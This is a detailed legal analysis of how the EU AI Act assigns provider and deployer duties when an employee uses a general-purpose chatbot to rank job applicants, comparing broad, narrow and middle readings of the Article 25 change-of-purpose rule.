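# Who is the provider and who is the deployer when employees use general-purpose AI for high-risk tasks

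## Providers, deployers and high-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most demanding rules concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to choose between job applicants, score exams or judge who should get a loan. The provider, roughly the company that makes the system, has heavier duties than the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

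Suppose an employer buys a general chatbot so that staff can draft emails and summarise meetings. A recruiter with 200 applications for one post pastes them in and asks for a ranking. If the employer had bought software made for ranking applicants, the software company would clearly be the provider and the employer the deployer, each with its own duties. With the chatbot, the roles are unclear, because its maker may never have offered it for hiring, the employer did not buy it for hiring, and nobody has altered its code. Either way, applicants face a machine's ranking that may keep them from getting the job.

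### What the terms mean

The definitions are in Article 3 of the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 3* help desk page has the full wording. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for it. A provider must meet both parts of this definition, so an employer that only subscribes to another company's chatbot is not its provider. In the example, the chatbot's maker is initially the provider.

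A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in "a personal non-professional activity". The recruiter works under the employer's authority, so the employer is the deployer, at least where it has allowed the tool. The definition has no risk threshold, so an employer whose staff use a chatbot only for meeting notes is still the deployer of an AI system, though it may not be the deployer of a high-risk one. Most of what follows depends on that distinction.

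A general-purpose AI model is a model of "significant generality" that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A general-purpose AI system is a product that runs on such a model and can "serve a variety of purposes", such as the chatbot itself. The Act sets out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Only systems can be classified as high-risk, so the classification that matters for the recruiter's employer is the chatbot's, not the underlying model's.

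Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer "or for own use", in both cases "for its intended purpose". Because own use counts, a company that builds a hiring tool for its own recruiters and gives it the company's name can be a provider even if it never sells a copy.

The rest of the analysis depends on the system's intended purpose, which means "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. The definition does not include the recruiter's own purpose in pasting in the applications, even if that purpose was clear.

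The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from predictable human behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding text released for consultation in May, describes misuse as "by definition, a use outside the intended purpose of the system". Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse, but the classification rules do not make a system high-risk merely because somebody will foreseeably misuse it.

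Lawmakers could have made those rules cover foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, as they recently did elsewhere in the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July 2026 and published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The rules on high-risk classification have no equivalent of this second category for a chatbot that will foreseeably be used to rank applicants.

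### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, a system can become high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law, which makes a system high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. For general chatbots, this route matters mainly in medicine.

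The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
5. access to essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each of these areas, only particular uses count as high-risk. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. A chatbot that answers staff questions about holiday entitlement is not high-risk, even though it relates to employment. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that do only limited or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them without a new act of the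 Parliament and Council.

Annex III is a list of purposes, and the provider decides what a system's purpose is. The same language model with the same text box can be high-risk when one company sells it for screening candidates and not high-risk when another sells it as a writing aid. This is sensible for most products, since a maker can hardly design, test and document a system for uses it never considered. For a general chatbot, however, it means that the recruiter's use of it to rank job applicants does not by itself settle whether the chatbot is legally a high-risk system.

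### How a user becomes a provider

Roles can change after a sale. Under Article 25(1), which the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives in its current form, any "distributor, importer, deployer or other third-party" counts as the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's obligations, in any of these circumstances:

- (a) They "put their name or trademark on a high-risk AI system" that is already on the market or in service. A contract may allocate the obligations differently.
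- (b) They "make a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system" that is already on the market or in service, and it "remains a high-risk AI system" afterwards.
- (c) They "modify the intended purpose of an AI system", general-purpose systems included, where that system "has not been classified as high-risk" and is already on the market or in service, "in such a way that the AI system concerned becomes" high-risk under Article 6.

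Points (a) and (b) apply only to systems that are already high-risk. Point (b) also requires a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its "initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. This definition hardly fits an ordinary chatbot, because the maker of a chatbot that was never high-risk will not have carried out such an assessment.

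That leaves point (c), the change-of-purpose rule, for the recruiter's case. It refers explicitly to general-purpose systems, so its drafters clearly had tools like chatbots in mind. But it fits poorly with the definition of intended purpose. If only the provider's intention counts, it is unclear how a deployer can change a system's purpose without rewriting its instructions or reselling it as something else. Lawyers disagree about whether using the chatbot for a new task is enough to change its purpose. In May 2026 the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

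When one of the three circumstances occurs, the original provider ceases to be the provider "of that specific AI system" and must help the new one. The Omnibus listed this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The obligation does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores the original provider's ban on hiring uses could therefore take on a provider's duties without a right to the documents it would need to carry them out.

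### What each role has to do

The table lists the main duties for high-risk systems. The deployer duties follow the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and the rest follow the marked-up text of the amended law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Matter | Provider (Article 16 and the articles behind it) | Deployer (Articles 26 and 27) |
|---|---|---|
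| Before first use | Carries out the conformity assessment, draws up the EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the system | As an employer, informs affected workers and their representatives; as a public authority, registers and refuses to use an unregistered system |
| Risk | Runs a risk management system for the system's whole life, covering intended use and foreseeable misuse | Monitors the system in operation; suspends use and raises the alarm if it presents a risk |
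| Data | Uses training, validation and testing data that are relevant and sufficiently representative | Sees to it that the input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Documents | Writes technical documentation and instructions for use; keeps the file for 10 years | Follows the instructions for use |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns oversight to people with competence, training and authority |
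| Logs | Builds in automatic logging; keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Performance | Achieves and declares suitable accuracy; ensures robustness and cybersecurity | No equivalent |
| Organisation | Maintains a quality management system and monitors the system after release | No equivalent |
| Failures | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that does not comply | Reports serious incidents at once, starting with the provider |
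| People affected | Meets EU accessibility requirements | Tells people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to; some deployers also assess the effect on fundamental rights |

Only a minority of deployers must carry out the fundamental rights assessment. Article 27 requires it of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses the credit-scoring or life and health insurance systems listed in Annex III. Before first using the system, these deployers must work out which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm it might do them and what to do if that harm occurs. They must then notify the authorities of the result. A city council that uses a high-risk system to hire an accountant therefore has to do the assessment, while a private manufacturer using the same system does not.

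A deployer's duties are mostly good management, and they depend on the provider's work throughout. The deployer can follow the instructions because the provider has written them for this use, and the person overseeing the system knows what to watch for because the provider has tested it and declared its accuracy.

A provider, unlike a deployer, must have a quality management system that covers at least 13 matters, from design control to the responsibilities of management. It must also examine the training data for bias and draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. An employer can hardly do this for a chatbot whose model another company trained on undisclosed data. The conformity assessment must also come before anyone puts the system into service, so an employer that becomes a provider through something a recruiter did has already missed the deadline.

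Two provisions reduce the provider's paperwork, though neither addresses the training data. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, because notified bodies (outside assessors) currently deal only with biometrics among Annex III systems, as recital 43 of the European Union's amending regulation confirms. Small and medium-sized firms, and those in the next size category, may use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

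### Three possible outcomes

Article 26 binds only deployers of high-risk systems, not every deployer who uses an AI system for a high-risk task. The recruiter's employer may therefore be in any of three positions.

In the provider outcome, the employer has made the chatbot high-risk by modifying its intended purpose, so it must meet all the obligations in the middle column of the table. It must also meet those in the right-hand column, because it still uses the system under its own authority and is therefore still a deployer.

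The employer is a deployer if the maker's own materials present the chatbot as suitable for hiring, because the chatbot was then high-risk before the recruiter used it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot would also be high-risk if its maker presents it as good for everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. When the chatbot is already high-risk, the maker is the provider, and the employer has only the duties in the right-hand column.

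If the maker did not intend the chatbot for hiring, and the recruiter's use of it falls outside the intended purpose but does not count as modifying that purpose, the chatbot does not become high-risk. Neither the maker nor the employer then has any of the duties in the table. The employer is still a deployer in the general sense, with the few duties that apply to any AI system, and data protection and discrimination law still apply.

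The recruiter does the same thing in all three cases. The employer's legal position depends on the maker's documentation and on how one verb is read. If the maker clearly rules out hiring, its chatbot is not high-risk when the employer gets it. That removes the middle position, so the employer is either a full provider or has no high-risk duties. This also affects applicants. Article 26 gives them the right to know that they are subject to a high-risk system, but they lack that right when the employer has no high-risk duties, even though a chatbot that nobody has tested for hiring seems more likely to rank them badly than a product made and assessed for that purpose.

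Being classed as a provider is the alarming outcome for employers. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an article in the legal news outlet *CEE Legal Matters*, discusses the case of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's rules forbid it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, called the change-of-purpose provisions potentially a "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers without realising it. The extent of the risk depends on whether use alone can change a system's intended purpose. Companies also have more time to prepare than they did when Scannell spoke.

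### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, chiefly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

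| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
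| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I systems |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to hiring until 2 December 2027, or to systems that are high-risk through product safety law, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The European Commission dates the start of enforcement to August 2026, but authorities can enforce only rules that already apply. An employer whose recruiter ranks applicants with a chatbot in December 2026 is therefore not in breach of Article 16 or Article 26, on any reading of the change-of-purpose rule.

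Some of the Act's rules already apply to employers. They may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. They must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The Omnibus softened this duty. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could, but the new Article 4 expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A short course on what the company chatbot should and should not be used for would be a natural way to comply, and it might also stop recruiters from pasting job applications into it.

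Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. It is unclear how this applies to the recruiter. An employer that began ranking applicants with a chatbot in 2026 might argue that its high-risk system, if it has one, was in service before December 2027 and that its design has not changed. That argument weakens each time the maker replaces the model behind the chatbot, because a new model looks very much like a significant design change.

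## A recruiter ranks job applicants with a general chatbot

An employer licenses a general chatbot for its office staff and leaves it unaltered. The seller consistently excludes hiring from the chatbot's intended uses in its terms, sales material and documentation, so the exclusion is valid. One of the employer's recruiters has 200 CVs for a single vacancy. She pastes them into the chatbot with the job description and asks for the best ten. Nobody has told her to do this or forbidden it. She reads only the ten CVs that the chatbot picks and invites six of those applicants to interview.

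It is hard to say how often this happens. The German law firm Heuking writes in *Should ChatGPT be classified as High-Risk AI?* (2025) that companies increasingly use generative AI to pre-select staff. *ChatGPT at work* (2026), by ULC Legal, a law firm writing on Slovak practice, lists pre-screening applicants among typical workplace uses and adds that many companies were using such tools before they had any internal rules on them. Both accounts are lawyers' impressions without figures, and both firms advise on the problem.

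### Applying the Act to one prompt

The employer is the deployer of the chatbot because the recruiter is using a licensed account to do her job. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that neither Article 3(4) nor recital 13 limits the type of use that counts, so it doesn't matter at this stage that the seller ruled out hiring. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, likewise classes employers as deployers when they only use other companies' systems. DATAKONTEXT's *Expertenwissen KI und Datenschutz* (2025), a German handbook, treats work done with a privately acquired chatbot as professional, so the recruiter's use would not be personal even if she used a private account.

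The recruiter's task is high-risk under the Act. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", and its examples include filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Picking ten people out of 200 is selection. According to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), tools that filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk under the Commission's draft.

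The employer might answer that the recruiter, not the chatbot, chose whom to interview. That would not help. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the draft guidelines human involvement has no effect on classification, since it cannot change the purpose for which a system is intended. Nor would the Article 6(3) exemption be available, because it never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026), a guest post by the advisory firm Nazareth & Partners, concludes that most matching and ranking tools do exactly this. A request for the best ten applicants asks for a judgement on each of the 200. (Asking for summaries is a harder case.)

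A product sold for ranking these CVs would therefore be high-risk. This chatbot was not high-risk when the employer licensed it, because its seller does not intend it for hiring.

That leaves the change-of-purpose rule in Article 25(1)(c), and most of its conditions are easy to check. The chatbot is already on the market, and nobody has classified it as high-risk. If the chatbot's intended purpose has become hiring, it is now high-risk, and the employer is its provider. What remains is whether the recruiter's prompt "modifies" that purpose, and there are three ways to answer:

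- On the broad reading, using the chatbot for a high-risk task is enough.
- On the narrow reading, the recruiter has departed from the intended purpose without modifying it.
- On the middle reading, the purpose changes only when the employer decides, as an organisation, to use the chatbot for hiring.

### The broad reading: use is enough

DLA Piper cautiously takes the broad view. It argues that the user decides what a multi-purpose tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT is for, so the user, rather than the seller, defines the intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". If that use is high-risk, the user "may assume provider obligations" under Article 25.

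The premise is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use intended by the provider. The European Commission repeats that definition in the draft guidelines that DLA Piper summarises. DLA Piper also believes the draft largely confirms its view that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden. But the paragraph it discusses is about how sellers present their products, and a seller that presents its product too broadly ends up with a high-risk system of its own. On users, the Commission says only that deployers "must be mindful" that they may take on provider duties, and then restates Article 25(1).

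A better argument for the same conclusion comes from *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024), written by computer scientists and lawyers at Saarland University and TU Dresden. They accept that the seller designates the system's purpose, but worry that a seller could designate only harmless purposes while its customers used the system for anything they liked, and nobody would have to meet the high-risk requirements. They read Article 25(1)(c) as meant to prevent this. A deployer that uses the system for a purpose other than the designated one also becomes a provider, which they call a "deployer-provider".

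This version does not require the user to have set the purpose from the start, but it assumes that "uses for another purpose" means the same as "modifies the intended purpose". Whether it does decides the recruiter's case. Hermanns and colleagues give no argument for the assumption, though their paper is a guide for programmers and does not set out to settle the point.

The list of people who can trigger the rule gives the broad reading some support. Article 25(1) includes deployers, who are by definition people who use a system. Lawmakers also expressly mentioned general-purpose systems, and the most obvious way for such a system to end up in hiring is that someone in a personnel department starts using it there. It would be odd if the rule did not cover that case. However, the list applies to all three points of Article 25(1). A deployer can put its own name on a high-risk system under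 point (a) or substantially modify one under point (b), so there is a reason to include deployers even if mere use never triggers point (c).

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, do not settle the question. Recital 84 restates the rule in nearly the same words. Under Recital 85, a general-purpose system may be used as a high-risk system by itself, without anyone building it into something else, which sounds like the recruiter's chatbot. But the recital refers to such use by other "providers". That wording presupposes that the user has become a provider, and the recital does not explain how.

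### The narrow reading: departing from a purpose does not modify it

The narrow reading follows the Act's definitions most closely, yet nobody seems to have defended it in print. On this reading, the chatbot's intended purpose is the one given in the seller's own documents. The recruiter's use of the chatbot doesn't alter those documents, so she has ignored that purpose but not changed it.

The recruiter's use of the chatbot is also what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", since it is easy to predict that people will paste CVs into a chatbot. If every use outside a system's intended purpose modified that purpose, misuse could not occur, because each such use would be a proper use of a system with a new purpose. The broad reading therefore needs a way to distinguish misuse from modification, and neither DLA Piper nor Hermanns and colleagues offer one.

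A defender of the broad reading can answer that the same act may be both misuse of the seller's system and a change of purpose by the employer. The definitions do not make the two mutually exclusive.

A stronger argument comes from the neighbouring rule on substantial modification. In the definition of that term, the purpose changes because somebody has changed the system, and a prompt does not change the chatbot. Article 25(1)(c) does not mention a change to the system, though, and *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), concludes that the trigger is a change of purpose rather than a technical change. If so, the employer can fall under the rule without modifying the chatbot. The purpose must still change, however, and it is difficult to say how it would in the recruiter's case.

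The wording is also circular. The employer becomes a provider only if the chatbot becomes high-risk, and the chatbot becomes high-risk only if its provider intends it for recruitment. So the employer's intention matters only if the employer is already the provider. A court could avoid this by treating the employer as the provider when applying the definition. Even then, it would have to look for the employer's intention in something like instructions, statements or documentation, and one recruiter's prompt is none of these.

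On the narrow reading, the rule still covers a reseller that markets a general chatbot for screening candidates and a company that builds a hiring tool on one. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing for personnel departments, warns employers that they could become providers if they customise or modify a system or put it into service under their own name. It does not list using an unaltered system for a new purpose. The omission is consistent with the narrow reading but is weak evidence for it, since the briefing covers the subject in two sentences.

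The main difficulty is that, although data protection and discrimination law would still protect the 190 people whose CVs nobody opened, the Act's specific protections for job applicants would be missing where the tool is least suited to the task. The Court of Justice interprets EU law in the light of its aims as well as its wording, so it might well refuse to accept this result.

### The middle reading: the organisation has to decide

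Under the middle reading, the employer would not become a provider when one recruiter acts alone, but would if it adopted the practice. No one seems to have defended this reading in print either, although CERRE comes close. CERRE compares two companies. The first builds a recruiting tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. This company becomes a provider. The second gives all its employees a general assistant. Its personnel staff still rank candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds the second case unclear and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation.

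The recruiter with 200 CVs falls between these two cases. Unlike the staff in CERRE's second company, she has handed over the ranking itself, but she has not built anything and her employer has made no decision about it. Elsewhere, CERRE considers AI agents that move into high-risk work on their own, and finds Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to purposes that do not come from "a deliberate deployment choice". If the rule is normally meant for deliberate choices, a recruiter's improvisation looks like a marginal case. CERRE does not draw that conclusion, and asks the Commission for guidance instead. The paper's series received support or input from members including Microsoft, whose Copilot is one of the assistants in question, though the views are the author's own.

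Some of DLA Piper's wording would also fit the middle reading. The firm places the burden on the entity "determining and directing" the high-risk use. An employer that doesn't know about the recruiter's shortcut is hardly directing it, so even DLA Piper, the main proponent of the broad reading, may not mean that a single prompt is enough.

The best textual argument for the middle reading comes from the definition of intended purpose, which is based on what the provider has written and stated. An employer that instructs staff in its recruitment procedure to shortlist candidates with the chatbot has written something very like instructions for use, with a new purpose in them. On this argument, an employer can give a system a documented purpose just as the seller can, but a person typing a question into it does not.

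However, Article 25 does not use words such as "deliberate" or "systematic", and a test based on them would be difficult to apply. If the recruiter ranks applicants for every vacancy over a year, and her manager praises her for her speed, at some point the employer has adopted the practice, but it is not obvious when. The test could also reward an employer for ignoring how its recruiters use the chatbot. An employer that writes a procedure, names the tool and trains its recruiters would become a provider with the full set of duties, while one that simply let the same thing happen would have none of them. And applicants lose as much from a single unapproved ranking as from an official one.

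### Deployer duties for a system without a provider

Some practitioners take a different position from all three. Heuking argues that ChatGPT belongs to no particular risk category at first, and that using it to review applications or prepare personnel decisions regularly makes it high-risk. This agrees with the broad reading, but the firm then gives the company only the duties of a deployer under Article 26 and does not mention Article 25. ULC Legal also treats the company as a deployer, and considers both the system's intended purpose and how it is deployed decisive.

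Treating the employer only as the deployer of a high-risk system does not fit the present law when the seller has validly excluded hiring. If the employer's use made the chatbot high-risk, the conditions of Article 25(1)(c) appear to be met, and the employer is also a provider. If the use did not make it high-risk, Article 26 does not apply. The approach has considerable merit as a proposal for reform, because applicants would learn that an AI system had helped to rank them, a competent person would have to oversee it, and the employer would not have to produce technical documentation for someone else's model.

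The first duty Heuking lists is that the company must use the system only for its intended purpose and according to the instructions. This chatbot's instructions exclude hiring, so the employer would breach it as soon as the duty applied.

### How the rule came to cover chatbots

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal already included a change-of-purpose rule. It treated anyone who changed a system's intended purpose as a provider, but only if the system was already high-risk. Hermanns and colleagues explain that the proposal was aimed at AI with a limited number of purposes, such as recruitment decisions, and that the arrival of large language models in late 2022 put the EU under pressure to widen it. The European Parliament records that the Parliament and Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final Article 25 also extended the change-of-purpose rule to systems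 that had not been high-risk, explicitly including general-purpose systems.

This history makes it difficult to argue that chatbots fall entirely outside the rule. Lawmakers saw that a system could move into a high-risk area after its sale, and they wanted someone to be responsible when it did. The history is less helpful on what "modify" means. The verb dates from 2021, when the typical system had one purpose and giving it another would normally have taken some engineering or at least a new set of instructions, whereas a chatbot user can do it by typing a sentence. Legislators kept the verb when they extended the rule to chatbots but didn't define it, so both sides can cite the history in their favor.

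### Whether an employer could do what a provider must

A common objection to the broad reading is that it gives the employer duties it cannot perform, above all the duty to examine training data it has never seen. Hermanns and colleagues raise this objection against their own interpretation. They doubt that the huge, lightly curated datasets behind general-purpose models would pass such an examination. They also doubt that a company further down the chain could find out, because model makers can withhold trade secrets and will probably disclose as little as possible. Further training on the employer's own hiring records would not solve this, since it is hard to establish what a model has retained from its original training.

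The chatbot's seller hosts it and may replace the underlying model at any time. In discussing a purpose-built hiring system, CERRE lists a vendor's swap of the underlying model among the changes that may count as a substantial modification, depending on what the original conformity assessment anticipated. An employer that managed to complete an assessment of the chatbot might have to repeat it because of an update the employer didn't request or notice.

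It is also unclear which system the employer would be the provider of. Under Article 25(2), the seller ceases to be the provider of "that specific AI system", but the sales department may use the same licensed chatbot to draft emails. Either the whole installation has become high-risk because a recruiter used it to rank applicants, or the high-risk system is only the recruiter's conversation, which has ended. The seller would also have lost its role as provider without knowing it. CERRE finds no direct duty on the new provider to notify the original one, and considers that sellers with many customers may be unable to monitor how all of them use the system.

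This may count against the broad reading less than employers would hope. A law can allow an activity only under conditions that some people cannot meet, and those people then have to refrain from it. The employer can buy a proper hiring tool, or its recruiter can read the CVs. Hermanns and colleagues discuss companies that build systems on general-purpose models. They acknowledge that limiting each company's duties to the parts it had developed itself would have been easier on business but would have left people with less protection.

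Still, a rule about who counts as a provider is an odd place for a prohibition. The Act lists prohibited practices separately in Article 5, and ranking applicants with a general chatbot is not among them. On the broad reading, one employee could also put a company in breach of the full set of provider duties in less than a minute, before anyone with authority over compliance knew about it. Duties such as running a quality management system presuppose an organisation that has set out to provide something.

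It would probably be fairer to assign duties according to what each party can influence. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyses how duties are allocated along the value chain, using principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. The recruiter's employer controls which CVs go in and how the answer is used, and it gains the time saved. The seller controls the model. Those facts would justify making the employer responsible for oversight and disclosure, but hardly for vouching for the training data. Article 25(1)(c) does not allow this split.

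### Where the readings disagree

The three readings give different answers for some ways of using the chatbot and nearly the same answer for others.

| What happens | Broad reading | Middle reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranks one set of CVs on her own initiative | Employer is a provider | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| She does so for every vacancy, and her manager knows | Employer is a provider | Unclear | No high-risk duties |
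| The employer's written procedure tells recruiters to do so | Employer is a provider | Employer is a provider | Unclear, as the procedure may count as new instructions for use |

For the single ranking, the better view is that the employer does not become a provider. The prompt does not change the chatbot's purpose, and if it did, almost any misuse would count as modification. This leaves a gap in protection, but that gap results from lawmakers' choice to classify systems by intended purpose. Stretching the word "modify" to close it would impose duties that do not fit the situation.

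By contrast, an employer with a written procedure has told its staff what the chatbot is for, and only a very strict version of the narrow reading would treat the purpose as still only the seller's. That employer should expect to be treated as a provider from December 2027. The Act's wording gives little help with the case in between, where a manager knows what the recruiter is doing and says nothing. The European Commission has promised that its separate guidelines on Article 25 will explain in more detail the use cases in which a deployer can become a provider.

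## The chatbot's seller permits or forbids high-risk uses

The recruiter's employer risked becoming a provider because the chatbot's seller had ruled out hiring in everything it published. If the seller's documents were different, the employer's legal position would change, and often improve, even if the recruiter still asked for the best ten of the same 200 CVs.

DLA Piper reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or the legal assistant Harvey are automatically high-risk because people could use them for tasks in Annex III. According to paragraphs 10 to 14 of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, the answer depends on how the seller presents the product.

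### How the Commission would read a seller's documents

Paragraph 10 restates the Act's definition of intended purpose and distinguishes it from misuse. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe the envisaged use and the system's functions, "leaving no ambiguity". A provider that intends its system for many contexts should describe them, so that others can tell whether any are high-risk.

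Paragraph 12 contains two rules for general-purpose systems. The first applies when a seller presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also ...". The Commission says this applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Any capable chatbot can rank CVs, so this qualification excludes hardly any of them.

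Under the second rule, a seller cannot avoid high-risk status by "merely asserting" in its terms of service that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote them. It has to describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

The Commission's list of relevant materials adds contractual arrangements, terms of service and usage policies to those in the Act. This is useful to sellers, because a usage policy is the natural place for a ban on high-risk uses. It may also give the same chatbot different purposes for different customers, if a seller excludes hiring in its standard terms but allows it in a contract with one large employer.

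Under paragraph 13, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk, and market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. The employer therefore has no formal say in how the chatbot is classified, although its duties depend on that classification. Paragraph 14 states that deployers may become providers under Article 25(1).

### No exclusion

Suppose the seller advertises its chatbot as an assistant for any task at work and never mentions hiring. Under paragraph 12, hiring is still one of the chatbot's intended purposes. The chatbot is therefore already high-risk when the employer licenses it, and the seller is the provider of a high-risk system, whether or not it knows this.

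The change-of-purpose rule does not apply to the employer. It applies only when someone modifies a system's purpose and the system becomes high-risk. The chatbot's purpose already included hiring, so the recruiter has not modified it, and the system was already high-risk. The rule covers systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", and this seller has probably never classified its chatbot that way, but that alone does not make the rule apply.

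The employer is therefore a deployer and has the duties in Article 26, such as telling applicants about the system and having a competent person oversee the rankings. A personnel department could arrange this fairly quickly.

However, much of the value would be missing. The employer has to follow the instructions for use, but a seller that never considered hiring will not have written any for that use. The person overseeing the rankings will have no accuracy figures for hiring and no list of typical errors to look for.

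Article 26 does not expressly require a private employer to check whether the seller has carried out a conformity assessment. Public authorities, however, may not use an unregistered high-risk system. A seller that does not consider its chatbot high-risk will not have registered it, so if the recruiter worked for a city council, the council would have to stop her.

The seller has by far the larger problem. Paragraph 12 refers to high-risk use cases in general, so the seller might have to assess and document its chatbot for scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and examining asylum applications as well as for hiring. Excluding high-risk uses and removing a few marketing pages would cost much less. If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, the main effect on general chatbots will probably be that more sellers forbid high-risk uses.

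An employer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a licensed chatbot, as many companies might want to do on their intranet. The rebranding rule in Article 25(1)(a) does not require the employer to sell the chatbot, so a new logo could be enough if the seller has excluded no high-risk uses and the chatbot is high-risk. If the seller has effectively excluded those uses, the chatbot is not high-risk, and rebranding it does not make the employer a provider under this rule.

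### An exclusion that the marketing contradicts

Suppose the seller's terms forbid customers to use the chatbot for selecting job applicants, but its web page for personnel departments shows a manager uploading a folder of CVs and receiving a shortlist. Paragraph 12 addresses sellers like this. The ban does not count, so the chatbot is high-risk, the seller is the provider and the employer is a deployer, just as if the seller had excluded nothing.

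Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, which may repeat the seller's ban on high-risk uses. If they do, the employer would have deployer duties because the ban is ineffective, yet would breach one of them by ignoring it. It would be unfair for a seller to rely on a ban that its own marketing undermines, but the Commission does not discuss this. The employer may also be in breach of contract, whether or not the ban is effective under the Act.

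A seller can advertise a chatbot to personnel departments for drafting job descriptions or answering questions about leave without promoting a high-risk use, because Annex III covers only particular uses within employment. A slogan about finding the best candidates faster comes much closer to promoting one. Material from an independent reseller should not count against the seller, because the relevant information under the Act is what the provider itself supplies.

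It is harder to say how the chatbot's behaviour affects whether a seller has forbidden a use. A seller may forbid using its chatbot for hiring in everything it publishes, yet the chatbot may still rank CVs whenever a customer asks. Paragraphs 10 to 14 do not require sellers to block such requests, and they list only material that a seller writes or says. A technical block would still be good evidence that the seller means what it has written.

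### A clear and consistent exclusion

If the seller explicitly forbids using the chatbot for hiring in its terms, documentation and marketing, and promotes nothing that contradicts this, the chatbot is not high-risk when the employer licenses it, so the seller has no high-risk duties. The employer has such duties only if the recruiter's use "modifies" the chatbot's intended purpose, and lawyers disagree about what counts as modifying it.

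Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another paper in CERRE's series, writes that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk domain "would likely qualify" as modifying its purpose, which would make the deployer a provider. He does not argue for this, since his subject is what happens afterwards. He also may not have a single recruiter's prompt in mind, because deploying a system in a domain sounds like something an organisation decides to do.

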